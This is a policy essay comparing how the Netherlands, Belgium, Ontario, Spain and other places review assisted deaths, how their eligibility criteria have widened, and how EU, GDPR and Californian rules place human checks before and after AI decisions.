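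Patients with an accumulation of old-age conditions accounted for over two-thirds of the fall in complex cases. Committee members sometimes debated whether a case belonged in this group or under "combination of conditions", so some cases may only have changed category. A severe flu epidemic in early 2018 may also have killed frail patients who would otherwise have asked for euthanasia. Reports involving advanced dementia, the condition in the Arends case, went from three to two, which is too few to show what caused the fall.

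Fewer reports could also mean that doctors hid more cases. The reporting rate was about the same in 2021 as in 2015, so any increase in hiding did not last, but nobody measured the rate in between.

Surveys don't suggest that many doctors fear the review. In 2022, 4% of doctors said they had refused a request because they feared the review and its consequences. None of the 131 doctors who described their experience of the reporting procedure had found it incriminating, although 15% found it a burden. The courts had cleared Arends by then, so we can't learn much from these answers about how doctors felt in 2018. One specialist in elderly care, interviewed for the evaluation, accepted that doctors make mistakes but thought that destroying a doctor over a mistake would discourage others from helping patients.

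The investigations probably made some doctors more cautious about complex cases, but they are unlikely to explain most of the fall. The counts don't show whether the patients whom doctors turned away were eligible, so it is unclear whether that caution did any good.

The committees may have become more cautious too. Their adverse findings fell from 12 in 2017 to two in 2020, then rose to 13 in 2022. Members have a reason to hesitate if they know that an adverse finding could expose a doctor to years of investigation. The dip could also have come from doctors taking more care, and with numbers this small, part of it could be chance.

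### Murder by poisoning

Belgium makes referral harder and the possible punishment heavier. Its commission needs a two-thirds majority to send a case to the public prosecutor. It made its first referral in 2015, 13 years after euthanasia became legal.

The Belgian euthanasia law originally named no offence for doctors who broke it. *Improving control over euthanasia of persons with psychiatric illness* (De Hert, Loos and colleagues, 2022) explains that prosecutors therefore had to use the general criminal code, under which a breach counts as murder by poisoning. The patient's consent is no defence to that charge. In principle, a doctor who consulted the wrong colleague faced the same charge as one who had killed a patient without being asked.

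Three doctors stood trial in Ghent in January 2020 over the 2010 euthanasia of the 38-year-old psychiatric patient. The commission had not referred the case. One of the woman's sisters complained, and in 2016 a pre-trial court decided against a trial, mainly because the commission had reportedly approved the euthanasia unanimously. No minutes of the commission's meeting were available. The family appealed. Two court-appointed experts concluded that the doctors had not met every legal requirement, and in 2018 a higher court sent the case to a jury.

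The trial brought out details that the commission would have struggled to find in a form:

- The doctor who performed the euthanasia had made only three short entries in his file on the request.
- He left the judgement of her psychiatric illness entirely to the consulted psychiatrist, although the law required him to make his own.
- One of the two required opinions was a note from her own family doctor, who was not independent of her. He collected it on the day she died.
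- His report reached the commission after 51 days, when the law allowed four working days, and contained factual errors.

The report was late but clear. De Hert and colleagues concluded that the checks by the doctor, the consulted doctors and the commission had all failed. Their account is not fully independent, because the family had appointed one of them to examine the medical file. They mainly recommended better checks before the death, including opinions from two psychiatrists and a face-to-face discussion between all the doctors involved.

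The jury deliberated for eight hours and acquitted all three doctors. It could only convict them of murder or acquit them, even if it thought a doctor had been careless. Belgium's highest court later faulted the acquittal of the doctor who performed the euthanasia, but under Belgian law the acquittal stood, and a civil court had to decide whether he owed the family damages.

That court first asked the Constitutional Court about the penalties. In October 2022 the Constitutional Court ruled that it was unconstitutional to punish every breach of the euthanasia law, however minor, as poisoning, which left parliament to provide for lighter penalties. Flemish newspapers had already taken up the issue. De Hert and colleagues, who studied their coverage, list the penalties for doctors among the main points of dispute. In one headline they quote, a newspaper reported that family doctors were withdrawing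 from euthanasia cases, though this doesn't show how many did.

### From a conversation to the police

The Canadian province of Ontario uses a wider range of responses. The chief coroner's office reviews reported assisted deaths after they happen. For a minor problem, it can speak informally with the doctor or nurse practitioner. For more serious or repeated problems, it can send written advice or a formal notice, report the clinician to the professional regulator and, as a last resort, refer the case to the police.

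In 2024 the American magazine *The New Atlantis* reported, citing leaked documents, that the office had recorded 428 possible breaches of the rules and referred none to the police. Critics say the office knew about possible crimes and did not disclose them. The main defence of the office is that a breach does not necessarily mean a wrongful death. For example, Canadian law requires clinicians to tell the pharmacist what the drugs are for, and a clinician who forgets has broken the law without harming the patient.

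The total of 428 doesn't show whether the critics are right, because it combines breaches of very different seriousness. Critics would have a strong case if the office had responded to the death of an ineligible patient with a friendly conversation, but a weak one if nearly all the breaches were paperwork errors. An annual count of breaches by type and response would let outsiders judge their case.

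A body that can respond mildly to problems seems to record more of them. Ontario has about half as many assisted deaths a year as the Netherlands, yet its office recorded many times more possible breaches than the Dutch committees did. Part of the difference arises because Dutch committees settle small questions by phone and never count them as breaches.

### When the only sanction is severe

A reviewer who can only approve a case or make a criminal referral will approve many cases that deserve something in between. The reviewer may think the doctor made a real mistake but does not deserve a murder investigation. The official record then shows no mistake, and other doctors learn nothing from the case. A higher maximum penalty can make this worse, because it gives the reviewer a stronger reason to approve. An AI regulator that could only ban a whole system would have the same problem when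 it found a small fault.

Dutch committees can approve a case and still criticise how the doctor handled it. In one case, an independent psychiatrist refused to say whether a psychiatric patient was capable of deciding. The doctor then consulted another psychiatrist, who thought she was. The committees' code required the doctor to ask formally for an expert opinion on that point, and the doctor had not done so. The committee approved the euthanasia and added a "point for improvement" to its verdict. This is a sensible response, but because the case was approved, the criticism is not included in the count of adverse findings.

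Severe sanctions can also discourage reporting. A Dutch doctor who reports a doubtful case risks an investigation, but if the doctor calls it palliative sedation and reports nothing, a committee will probably never review the case. If legislators raise penalties without making unreported cases easier to find, they mostly increase the risk for honest doctors.

Mild sanctions have the opposite weakness, because a doctor can ignore a phone call. Even so, small signals sometimes work. One family doctor told the Dutch evaluators that they had left a question on the form blank and received a different kind of letter back. The doctor was shocked and never forgot that question again. This is one anecdote about a conscientious person, and the doctors who most need correcting may react differently.

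Mild responses are more likely to deter if the next one is harsher. The Dutch conditional dismissal works this way, since a second offence reopens the first case. To test whether it deters, the committees could publish how many doctors received another adverse finding after a conditional dismissal and compare that with the number after an unconditional one. With nine conditional dismissals in six years, a clear answer would take a long time. Ontario's hundreds of cases would make a better test, provided its office recorded which clinicians had broken the rules before.

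The chance of punishment is too small to explain much of Dutch doctors' behaviour. Only one of 91,565 reports led to a prosecution, which ended without a conviction. Yet doctors described some tension while waiting for the verdict on their reports, and one hospital specialist spoke of guilt and sleepless nights until the letter came. The wish to have a colleague confirm that they acted properly may influence doctors more than the criminal law does.

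### Two proposals and the government's answer

A Dutch doctor who does not meet all six criteria loses the exemption from the ban on euthanasia and could in theory face the maximum sentence of 12 years. In 2023, the evaluation proposed two changes.

The first was to consider presuming that a doctor who reports has acted lawfully. The doctor would become a suspect only if prosecutors found grounds for suspicion after the committee's review. The evaluators took the idea from the rules on police officers who use force, and argued that it would be appropriate because committees rarely find a breach.

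The second was to make breaking the due care criteria a separate offence. Doctors would then be accused of not following the rules rather than of unlawfully ending a life. Parliament could also decide which criteria were serious enough for the criminal law. An earlier evaluation had suggested removing the medical care criterion from the criminal law, but the government of the day declined.

The government rejected both proposals in June 2024, in the letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Against the presumption, it made four main arguments:

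- Prosecutors already treat a doctor as a suspect only when they open a full investigation, so the change would make little practical difference.
- Few doctors refuse requests out of fear of the review.
- Police officers sometimes have a duty to use force, but no doctor has a duty to perform euthanasia.
- Patients might come to see euthanasia as a right and put more pressure on doctors, a third of whom already feel pressure from society to perform it.

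It rejected the separate offence because the current law expresses the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It added that prosecutors already distinguish between serious and minor breaches, and that they asked for no punishment in the only trial.

The argument about pressure is reasonable, though the letter gives no evidence that the legal wording affects what patients ask for. The argument from fear is weaker than it looks, because the survey had no direct question about how secure doctors felt under the law. The government conceded this and promised to consider adding one to the next evaluation.

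The argument for leaving the offence as it is depends on prosecutors using their discretion well. So far they have been lenient, even where their own guideline points towards prosecution. But a guideline is easier to change than a law, and new prosecutors could apply the present one more strictly without a vote in parliament. A separate offence would protect doctors more firmly, but it would also give prosecutors a charge they might be willing to use, so it could lead to more convictions of doctors, with lighter sentences.

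## Noticing when eligibility criteria widen

Doctors and committees may gradually read the legal criteria more broadly and accept requests that most doctors would once have refused. The rate of adverse findings would not reveal this, because reviewers whose views had changed along with the doctors' would not object. *Het RISE-onderzoek* (2026), a study of the increase in euthanasia by van Wijngaarden, van Thiel and colleagues for the Dutch health ministry, found that euthanasia rose from 1.6% to 5.8% of Dutch deaths between 1999 and 2024, while adverse findings stayed below 0.5% of reports.

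Criteria drift is a change over time in the kinds of cases doctors and reviewers accept, through new law, new interpretation or changed practice. A caseload can grow without drift if more people who would always have qualified request assisted dying. The table distinguishes five causes of a changing caseload, with a test for each.

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New statute | Canada, 2021; Belgium, 2014 | Count newly eligible patients from the day the law took effect |
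| Court ruling | Colombia, 2021 | Check whether approvals of newly eligible patients begin with the ruling |
| Review body's interpretation | Dutch Euthanasia Codes | Have current reviewers judge old files without seeing the verdicts |
| Demand, or doctors' willingness | Dutch requests, 2011 to 2022 | Compare the number of requests with the share granted to similar patients |
| Ageing population | Belgium, 2003 to 2023 | Compare rates within each age group over time |

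Eligibility criteria may be widening if doctors have become more willing to provide assisted dying and now accept patients whom they would once have considered ineligible. Population ageing and a rise in requests do not count as widening.

### New laws and court rulings

Canada's 2016 law covered only patients whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. The House of Commons of Canada's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code (medical assistance in dying)* (2020), which became law in March 2021, removed that condition. In openparliament.ca's *Bill C-7*, an MP presents the bill as a response to the Truchon case, in which a Quebec court had already struck down the condition. Anyone who relied on a test of dates alone would therefore attribute to Parliament a change that a court had prompted.

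A statute can also widen the criteria while barely changing the number of cases. In 2014 Belgium extended its law to minors who are close to death and suffering physically. In 2025 the Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia recorded one patient under 18 among 4,486.

Colombia's Constitutional Court decriminalised euthanasia for terminally ill patients in 1997 and extended it to people without a terminal prognosis in July 2021. According to *A Comprehensive Descriptive Matrix for the Restrictiveness of International Assisted Dying Programs*, the health ministry had issued detailed rules for adults just three weeks before the second ruling. Yearly totals could not separate the effects of the two changes. To do that, a researcher would need the date of each decision and the patient's prognosis, including for patients the hospital committees refused.

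### Canada and mental illness

As of early December 2026, mental illness alone does not qualify anyone for assisted dying in Canada. The 2021 law excluded it only until March 2023. Parliament extended the exclusion by a year through Bill *C-39*, and later by another three. The exclusion now expires on 17 March 2027, according to *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion* (Magennis and Carlson, 2026), an article in an advocacy newsletter.

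The justice minister, Sean Fraser, announced on 7 October 2026 that the government wants to keep the exclusion indefinitely, as Van Dyk (2026) reported in *Liberals to exclude people who solely suffer from mental illness from MAID*. ("MAID" is Canada's abbreviation for medical assistance in dying.) That day the Commons voted down a private member's bill with the same aim, but the government tabled its own, Bill C-41, on 27 October. It passed second reading on 17 November by 225 votes to 89, according to Horizon's *Assisted-dying legislation advances in Parliament amid controversy over safeguards* (2026), and went to the justice committee. If the bill fails and Parliament does nothing else, people whose only condition is mental illness will become eligible in March.

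The same bill would widen access by letting people request assisted dying in advance where their province or territory permits it, so a country can tighten some criteria while loosening others. Some Conservative MPs wanted separate votes on the two changes, and a Liberal who had chaired a committee on assisted dying agreed, according to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026).

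Canada's expiry date also shows how eligibility can widen by default. In 2021 Parliament scheduled the extension, so the criteria will widen unless somebody acts. Parliament has already had to legislate twice to delay this.

### The same Dutch law, applied more widely

The Dutch due care criteria have not changed since 2002, but doctors now apply them to a wider range of patients. Cancer patients made up 90% of reported cases in 1999 and 54% in 2024. The table shows the three groups that the committees treat as complex.

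| Dutch reports | 2017 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 169 | 427 | 499 |
| Psychiatric disorder | 83 | 219 | 174 |
| Accumulation of old-age conditions | 293 | 397 | 475 |
| **Three groups together** | **545** | **1,043** | **1,148** |
| Share of all reports | 8.3% | 10.5% | 11.1% |

Dementia cases nearly tripled in eight years. Psychiatric cases more than doubled by 2024 and then fell by almost 21%. The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie do not explain either change, because they do not consider it their job to speculate about causes.

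The starting year affects how steep the climb looks. In 2019, after the fall in complex cases, the three groups made up only 6.3% of reports. They also account for only 16% of the growth in all reports between 2017 and 2025, so most of the Dutch increase came from cases other than dementia and psychiatry.

*Vierde evaluatie Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding* found that the committees had gradually given more weight to the patient's own experience of suffering, both in judging the suffering and in deciding whether there was a reasonable alternative. The evaluators traced this shift through successive annual reports and Euthanasia Codes. They explained that the law had allowed for this shift from the start, because lawmakers deliberately worded the criteria loosely to leave room for changes in society's views.

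In cases of advanced dementia, for example, committees tend to treat the diagnosis itself as showing that the suffering has no prospect of improvement. Since the Supreme Court's rulings in the Arends case, they have also given doctors more room to work out what a patient meant by a written request, for instance by asking relatives.

Much of this change happened in public. In the files they read, the evaluators found little difference between the Codes and what the committees did. Clearer rules may have encouraged wider use, since a doctor who knows exactly where the limit is can go closer to it. Van Wijngaarden and colleagues found that guidance from the committees and the medical associations had become more detailed, which gave doctors more certainty and in effect broadened the circumstances in which they performed euthanasia.

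Comparing the Codes reveals only the changes the committees announced. To look for unannounced changes, today's members could judge files from 2005 or 2010, mixed with recent ones, with the dates and verdicts removed. If they approved cases their predecessors had faulted, that would be direct evidence of drift. But earlier committees faulted very few cases, and requests that doctors refused never reached them, so old refusals from doctors' own records would make better test material.

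The evaluators recommended more research into how doctors and committees interpret the criteria. Van Wijngaarden and colleagues have since followed nine euthanasia requests through interviews and observation. Patients strongly influenced how doctors understood their suffering, but the doctors' own convictions and clinical experience also mattered a great deal, especially when the suffering was harder to see. Because the study covers only nine recent requests, it cannot show whether doctors used to decide differently.

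### More requests, or more acceptances?

The evaluators thought rising demand was probably the main reason for the Dutch increase. The estimated number of requests doctors received for euthanasia in the near future rose from 13,400 in 2011 to 17,900 in 2016 and 21,600 in 2022. Doctors' willingness to perform euthanasia did not change during the evaluation period.

The evaluators' own figures suggest that demand is only part of the answer. Requests grew by 21% between 2016 and 2022, while reports of euthanasia grew by 32% in the shorter period from 2017 to 2022. The death certificate study points the same way. Of the people who died in 2015, 8.4% had explicitly asked for euthanasia or assisted suicide, compared with 8.0% in 2021. But doctors granted a growing share of these requests: 37% in 2005, 45% in 2010, 55% in 2015 and 67% in 2021. Multiplying the share who asked by the share granted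 gives the proportion of all deaths:

2015: 8.4% × 55% = 4.6%

2021: 8.0% × 67% = 5.4%

On these figures, the whole increase in that proportion came from doctors granting more requests. The low response rate in 2021 makes this uncertain, and the evaluators had no clear explanation for it.

An increase in granted requests does not necessarily mean that doctors have lowered their standards. In 59% of the requests they did not grant in 2021, the patient died before the final decision. If patients ask earlier or doctors work faster, doctors will grant more requests under the same criteria.

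Patients may also find a willing doctor more easily. By 2022, half of all doctors had referred a patient elsewhere at least once, for example to the Euthanasia Expertise Centre, up from one in five in 2016. The centre's consultants also support doctors who handle difficult requests themselves. Doctors called them in 642 times in 2025, up from 587 in 2024, according to Expertisecentrum Euthanasie's *2025 in beeld*. If a patient whose own doctor refuses can go to a specialist who accepts, the number of cases rises even though neither doctor has changed their mind.

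Doctors' values have shifted more than their stated willingness to perform euthanasia. The share who agreed that everyone has the right to decide about their own life and death rose from 47% in 2005 to 62% in 2022. This could affect how doctors judge a borderline request without making them more willing to perform euthanasia in general.

The death certificate study is weakest for the patients whose eligibility is most disputed. It starts from deaths, so it misses patients whom doctors refused and who are still alive, and people with psychiatric disorders or chronic illnesses often live for years after a refusal. A better test would follow a sample of requests from the day they are made, with enough detail to check whether doctors have become more likely to accept similar patients.

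Between 2013 and 2024, euthanasia rose from 5.55% to 8.36% of deaths in the Dutch postcode areas with the highest rates, and from 0.96% to 2.31% in those with the lowest. The municipalities with the lowest rates were in the Bible Belt, the country's conservative Protestant region. The same law applies nationwide, so patients' wishes and doctors' attitudes probably explain most of the gap.

Demand can also rise for troubling reasons. Van Wijngaarden and colleagues interviewed professionals, some of whom linked requests to shortages in elderly care and care for people dying at home, and to waiting lists for mental health treatment. Such shortages could widen eligibility even if doctors interpret the law as before, because a doctor may conclude that a patient who cannot get treatment has no reasonable alternative.

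### How much of the Belgian rise ageing explains

The Dutch evaluators did not consider ageing an important cause of the growth, because most of it was among people under 80. Ageing explains more of the growth in Belgium. Wels and Hamarat analysed the commission's records from 2003 to 2023, including each patient's age group and sex. The records did not consistently include where patients lived, so the researchers used the language of the doctor's report as a substitute for region.

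The researchers ran two versions of a Poisson regression, a standard method for analysing counts. The first modelled the number of cases, and the second modelled cases relative to the number of people of the same age, sex and region living in Belgium that year. If demographic change had caused the entire rise, the second version would have shown no growth.

The number of euthanasia cases grew by about 7% a year and the rate by about 5%. Wels and Hamarat attribute between a quarter and a third of the overall rise to demographic change. Ageing has a large effect because people aged 90 or over had 13 times the rate of people in their fifties.

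Demographic change accounted for a growing share of the increase in cases. Up to 2015, the number of cases rose by 12% a year and the rate by 10%, so demographic change accounted for roughly a sixth of the annual growth. From 2016, cases rose by 5% a year and the rate by 3%, so its share was about two-fifths.

The other causes must explain the remaining two-thirds to three-quarters. Wels and Hamarat think much of the early growth came from patients and doctors getting used to a new law. This is plausible, but their method cannot distinguish it from doctors reading the criteria more broadly. They also had no data on patients' income or education, so they could not test the fear that poorer people are more at risk. Hamarat takes part in the work of the commission that supplied the data, which does not make the calculations wrong but is relevant to the article's conclusion that Belgium's safeguards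 appear effective.

That conclusion depends partly on which kinds of cases had increased. Psychiatric and dementia cases had not increased relative to cancer cases, and neither had cases where the doctor expected the patient to live for more than a year. Newer figures cast doubt on the finding about life expectancy.

| Belgium | All reported cases | Death not expected soon | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
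| 2002–2023 | 33,647 | 4,913 | 14.6% |
| 2024 | 3,991 | 932 | 23.4% |
| 2025 | 4,486 | 1,117 | 24.9% |

The change is recent, since the share was still 14.4% in 2020 and 2021. Psychiatric disorders and dementia explain little of it, with 70 cases each in 2025. In 640 of the 1,117 cases, the patient had a combination of chronic conditions. Such combinations accounted for 15% of all cases between 2002 and 2023 and 30% in 2025.

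Belgian law never required adult patients to be dying, so all these cases may have been lawful. It does require a further medical opinion and a month's wait when death is not near. Doctors may be accepting patients earlier in their illness, or they may have become more cautious about describing a frail patient's death as near. Independent doctors could test which explanation is right by estimating life expectancy from a mixture of old and new medical records.

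### A slippery slope, or a law working as intended?

Critics of legalisation call such trends a slippery slope. They argue that a country that permits euthanasia for some patients will come to accept it for others whom it would at first have refused. Defenders reply that the law already allowed for these cases, or that a parliament or court properly changed it.

A rising number of assisted deaths could occur with or without a slippery slope. To establish one, critics need to show that doctors accept patients whom lawmakers meant to exclude, and that accepting earlier cases led them to do so. Attitudes to illness and autonomy might have changed even without legal euthanasia. Comparing public opinion in similar countries with and without it would help to separate the two explanations.

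Wels and Hamarat found no evidence of a slippery slope in Belgium, where the law covered non-terminal illness from the start. They add that rates for psychiatric and cognitive conditions "have not risen uncontrollably". But critics shouldn't have to show an uncontrolled rise, because a slippery slope can be gradual.

Defenders of wider criteria need to show that people with the authority to widen them did so knowingly. Canada's 2021 law and Belgium's law on minors easily meet that test. It is harder to show this for the Netherlands. Dutch lawmakers worded the criteria openly, and the committees published their interpretations. But if the criteria may change with society's views, it is hard to say what would go beyond them, and a claim of lawful development means little if no case could disprove it. The evaluators warned that the legal requirements might erode as patients' own experience gained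 weight.

A committee that tried to follow society could also find public support for either a broad or a narrow reading of the criteria, depending on the question. In the evaluation's survey, 55% of Dutch citizens thought that people with severe psychiatric disorders should be able to qualify for euthanasia, but only 39% supported a psychiatrist who helped a 48-year-old patient to die in a hypothetical case. The pattern was reversed for dementia, where 59% agreed that patients who no longer understand what is happening should be able to qualify, but 85% supported a doctor who acted on one such patient's earlier written wish.

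The Dutch parliament has at least had chances to object. In January 2024 it asked for research into the rise in euthanasia, which led to the study by van Wijngaarden and colleagues. Most participants in that study saw the increase as a logical result of practice keeping up with changes in society. However, many of them worked with euthanasia or had personal experience of it, so their view is not an independent check.

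Dutch practice has clearly widened, and much of the widening happened openly, which favours the view that it is lawful development. The recent fall in psychiatric cases and Canada's retreat on mental illness also favour that view, because they are evidence against the idea that widening can't be stopped. The critics' central claim remains untested, because nobody has checked whether the patients doctors accept today would have met the criteria as people understood them in 2002.

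### Would prior approval keep the criteria steadier?

Prior approval cannot stop a parliament or court from changing the law. Colombian committees already had to approve each case when the Constitutional Court dropped the requirement for a terminal prognosis. Victoria had a permit system, and its parliament still voted to loosen the law. At most, prior approval could slow changes in how doctors and reviewers interpret an unchanged law.

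Appeals may push interpretation in the other direction. Hardly anyone in Spain challenges an approval, so most corrections there favour acceptance. Dutch courts face a similar imbalance because the committees refer only the cases they have faulted, so a court can find that the committees were too strict but rarely gets a chance to find that they were too lenient.

The Spanish figures don't show greater stability so far. The fall in refusals since 2023 could reflect better applications, a looser standard or both. Spain's law may also be too new to show a change like the Dutch one. The Dutch law took effect in 2002, but the share of cases in which doctors thought they had shortened life by more than six months stayed below 3% until 2015, when it reached 15%. It was 19% in 2021.

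Victoria has required prior approval since 2019, but its original law also required a life expectancy of no more than six months, or 12 for neurodegenerative diseases. Doctors can get a prognosis wrong, but they have less room to reinterpret "six months" than "unbearable suffering". If practice stayed steadier in Victoria than in the Netherlands, the reason could be this wording rather than prior approval. Spain is a better comparison with the Netherlands because its criteria also call for judgement, though the two countries' laws still differ and Spain has far fewer cases.

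Spain is better placed than the Netherlands to detect drift, because its commissions also learn about doctors' refusals and Dutch committees do not. The Spanish commissions could publish the yearly refusal rate for patients with several illnesses. If that rate fell steadily while the patients remained similar, the standard would probably have loosened.

Reviewers under either design could also judge the same invented borderline cases every year. The names and minor details would need to change each time so that reviewers didn't recognise the cases. If the verdicts changed, that would suggest the reviewers' standard had changed, since neither ageing nor rising demand could have affected the cases.

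## What the law requires before and after an AI decision

The committees that review assisted deaths examine each patient's case individually. Laws on AI mostly require checks on the system rather than on individual decisions, and often leave those checks to the company that built the system or the organisation that uses it. The table sorts the main European and American checks by timing and by what they cover.

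| Check | When | Covers | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment (EU AI Act) | Before sale | System | Usually the maker |
| Impact assessment (EU AI Act) | Before first use | System in one setting | The organisation using it |
| Human oversight (EU AI Act) | During use | System design, so that staff can stop single cases | Staff of the organisation using it |
| Permission for live facial recognition by police (EU AI Act) | Before, or within 24 hours if urgent | Each use | A court or independent authority |
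| Monitoring and incident reports (EU AI Act) | After | System | The maker |
| Explanation (EU AI Act) | After | Single case | The organisation using it |
| Limits on purely automated decisions (GDPR) | Before, or after on request | Single case | Staff of the organisation that decides |
| Clinician's decision on denials (California) | Before | Single case | A clinician working for the insurer |
| Clearance of medical devices (US) | Before sale | System | Food and Drug Administration |
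| Adverse-event reports (US) | After | Single events, used to judge the system | Makers and hospitals |

Of these checks, only American device clearance and the facial recognition rule normally require an outsider's agreement in advance, and the facial recognition rule has an exception for emergencies.

### Approving a system in Europe

The EU AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers, deciding on public benefits and assisting judges. Annex I covers AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery.

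Before selling a high-risk system, its maker (the "provider") must carry out a conformity assessment. This establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most Annex III systems, the provider does the following:

1. It checks its own quality management system against the Act.
2. It compares the system's technical documentation with the requirements.
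3. It confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

The provider of a hiring tool or credit-scoring system certifies it without needing outside approval first. Authorities can demand the documents later but, unlike the Dutch committees, they don't read every file. Biometric systems may need certification by an independent body, depending on which technical standards the provider has followed. AI in medical devices goes through the procedure for those devices, which often involves such a body.

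A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so a system can keep learning within limits set in advance.

Some organisations that use a system ("deployers") must also assess its impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who the system will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They send the results to a national authority but do not have to wait for permission. The assessment can reveal a problem that the provider could not have foreseen, such as an office having too few staff to check the alerts from a sound fraud detector.

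### Someone who can overrule the system

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, writes that an overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

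These articles require the system and the office using it to be set up so that someone could intervene. They do not generally require anyone to review each case before the decision takes effect. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, notes that a regulator can easily see whether a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but cannot easily tell whether that person could catch an error. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who is unable to overturn its output.

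The Act is stricter about identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate. The rule resembles the requirement for two doctors in assisted dying and has the same limit, since both people may work for the organisation that wants to act.

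The Act has stricter rules for police use of live facial recognition in public spaces. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance, which is the Act's clearest requirement for approval of individual cases. In an emergency, police may start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. This exception is possible because police can stop surveillance and delete what they collected. It would not work for euthanasia, because a commission's refusal a day later would come too late.

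### Monitoring, incidents and explanations

After selling a system, the provider must collect data on how it performs for as long as it is in use. The provider must also report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or a disruption of infrastructure.

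The duty to report begins when the provider establishes that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident. A provider that blames a bad outcome on the customer's staff may see nothing to report, like the Dutch doctors who gave morphine and did not think of it as euthanasia. A wrongly rejected job application is even harder to recognise as an incident, because the applicant and the employer may never learn that the rejection was wrong.

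The Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of most kinds of Annex III system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision, whether the system made the decision or only recommended it. The right is a "fire alarm" in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, because it depends on someone asking. It provides only an explanation, so anyone who wants a different outcome has to use another law.

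Liability law offers one such route, though a narrow one. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, covers software. Bauer notes that it makes companies disclose evidence, and lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm where the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove. People can claim compensation under the directive for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a refused loan. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025.

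### Sixteen months later than planned

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Annex III rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under Annex I, Bauer gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, which include conformity assessment, human oversight and impact assessment. The rules on monitoring, incidents and explanations are in another chapter, but they apply only to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before December 2027 either. The separate rule on live facial recognition has applied since February 2025.

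The delay may also leave some systems permanently exempt. Systems already on the market when the duties begin in December 2027 must comply only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. A company that expects to fail the assessment therefore has a reason to launch before that date and change little afterwards. Until the duties begin, Europeans who object to an automated decision must rely mainly on an older privacy law.

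### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, state their own view and contest the decision.

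Article 22 requires a person to take part before a decision takes effect, unless an exception applies. Under an exception, the decision can be fully automated, and a person reviews it afterwards only if someone objects. In either case, that person can be an employee of the company that made the decision.

The word "solely" seemed to give companies an easy way to avoid the rule. For example, a lender could buy a score from another company and have an employee sign the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

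The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges also worried that if only the lender's step counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to because it had not calculated it.

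The ruling means that a decision formally made by a person on an AI's recommendation can count in law as made by the AI, depending on how the person uses the recommendation. The court did not say how much reliance is too much, but an auditor could measure it by counting how often lenders grant a loan despite a poor score. If they hardly ever do, the score is in effect determining the decision. An auditor could likewise count how often staff at a benefits office approve claims that a program marks as suspect.

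In February 2025 the court also strengthened the right to know how such a decision was made. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that handing over a formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

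### A clinician must refuse, but software may approve

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a person to decide before a health insurer can deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make these decisions, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators may inspect it.

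The law does not stop software from approving care by itself. Spain's euthanasia procedure does the reverse, requiring more people to approve a request than to refuse it. The difference makes sense because each law requires the extra person where a mistake would hurt the patient most. Insurers also have financial reasons to look for wrongly approved claims.

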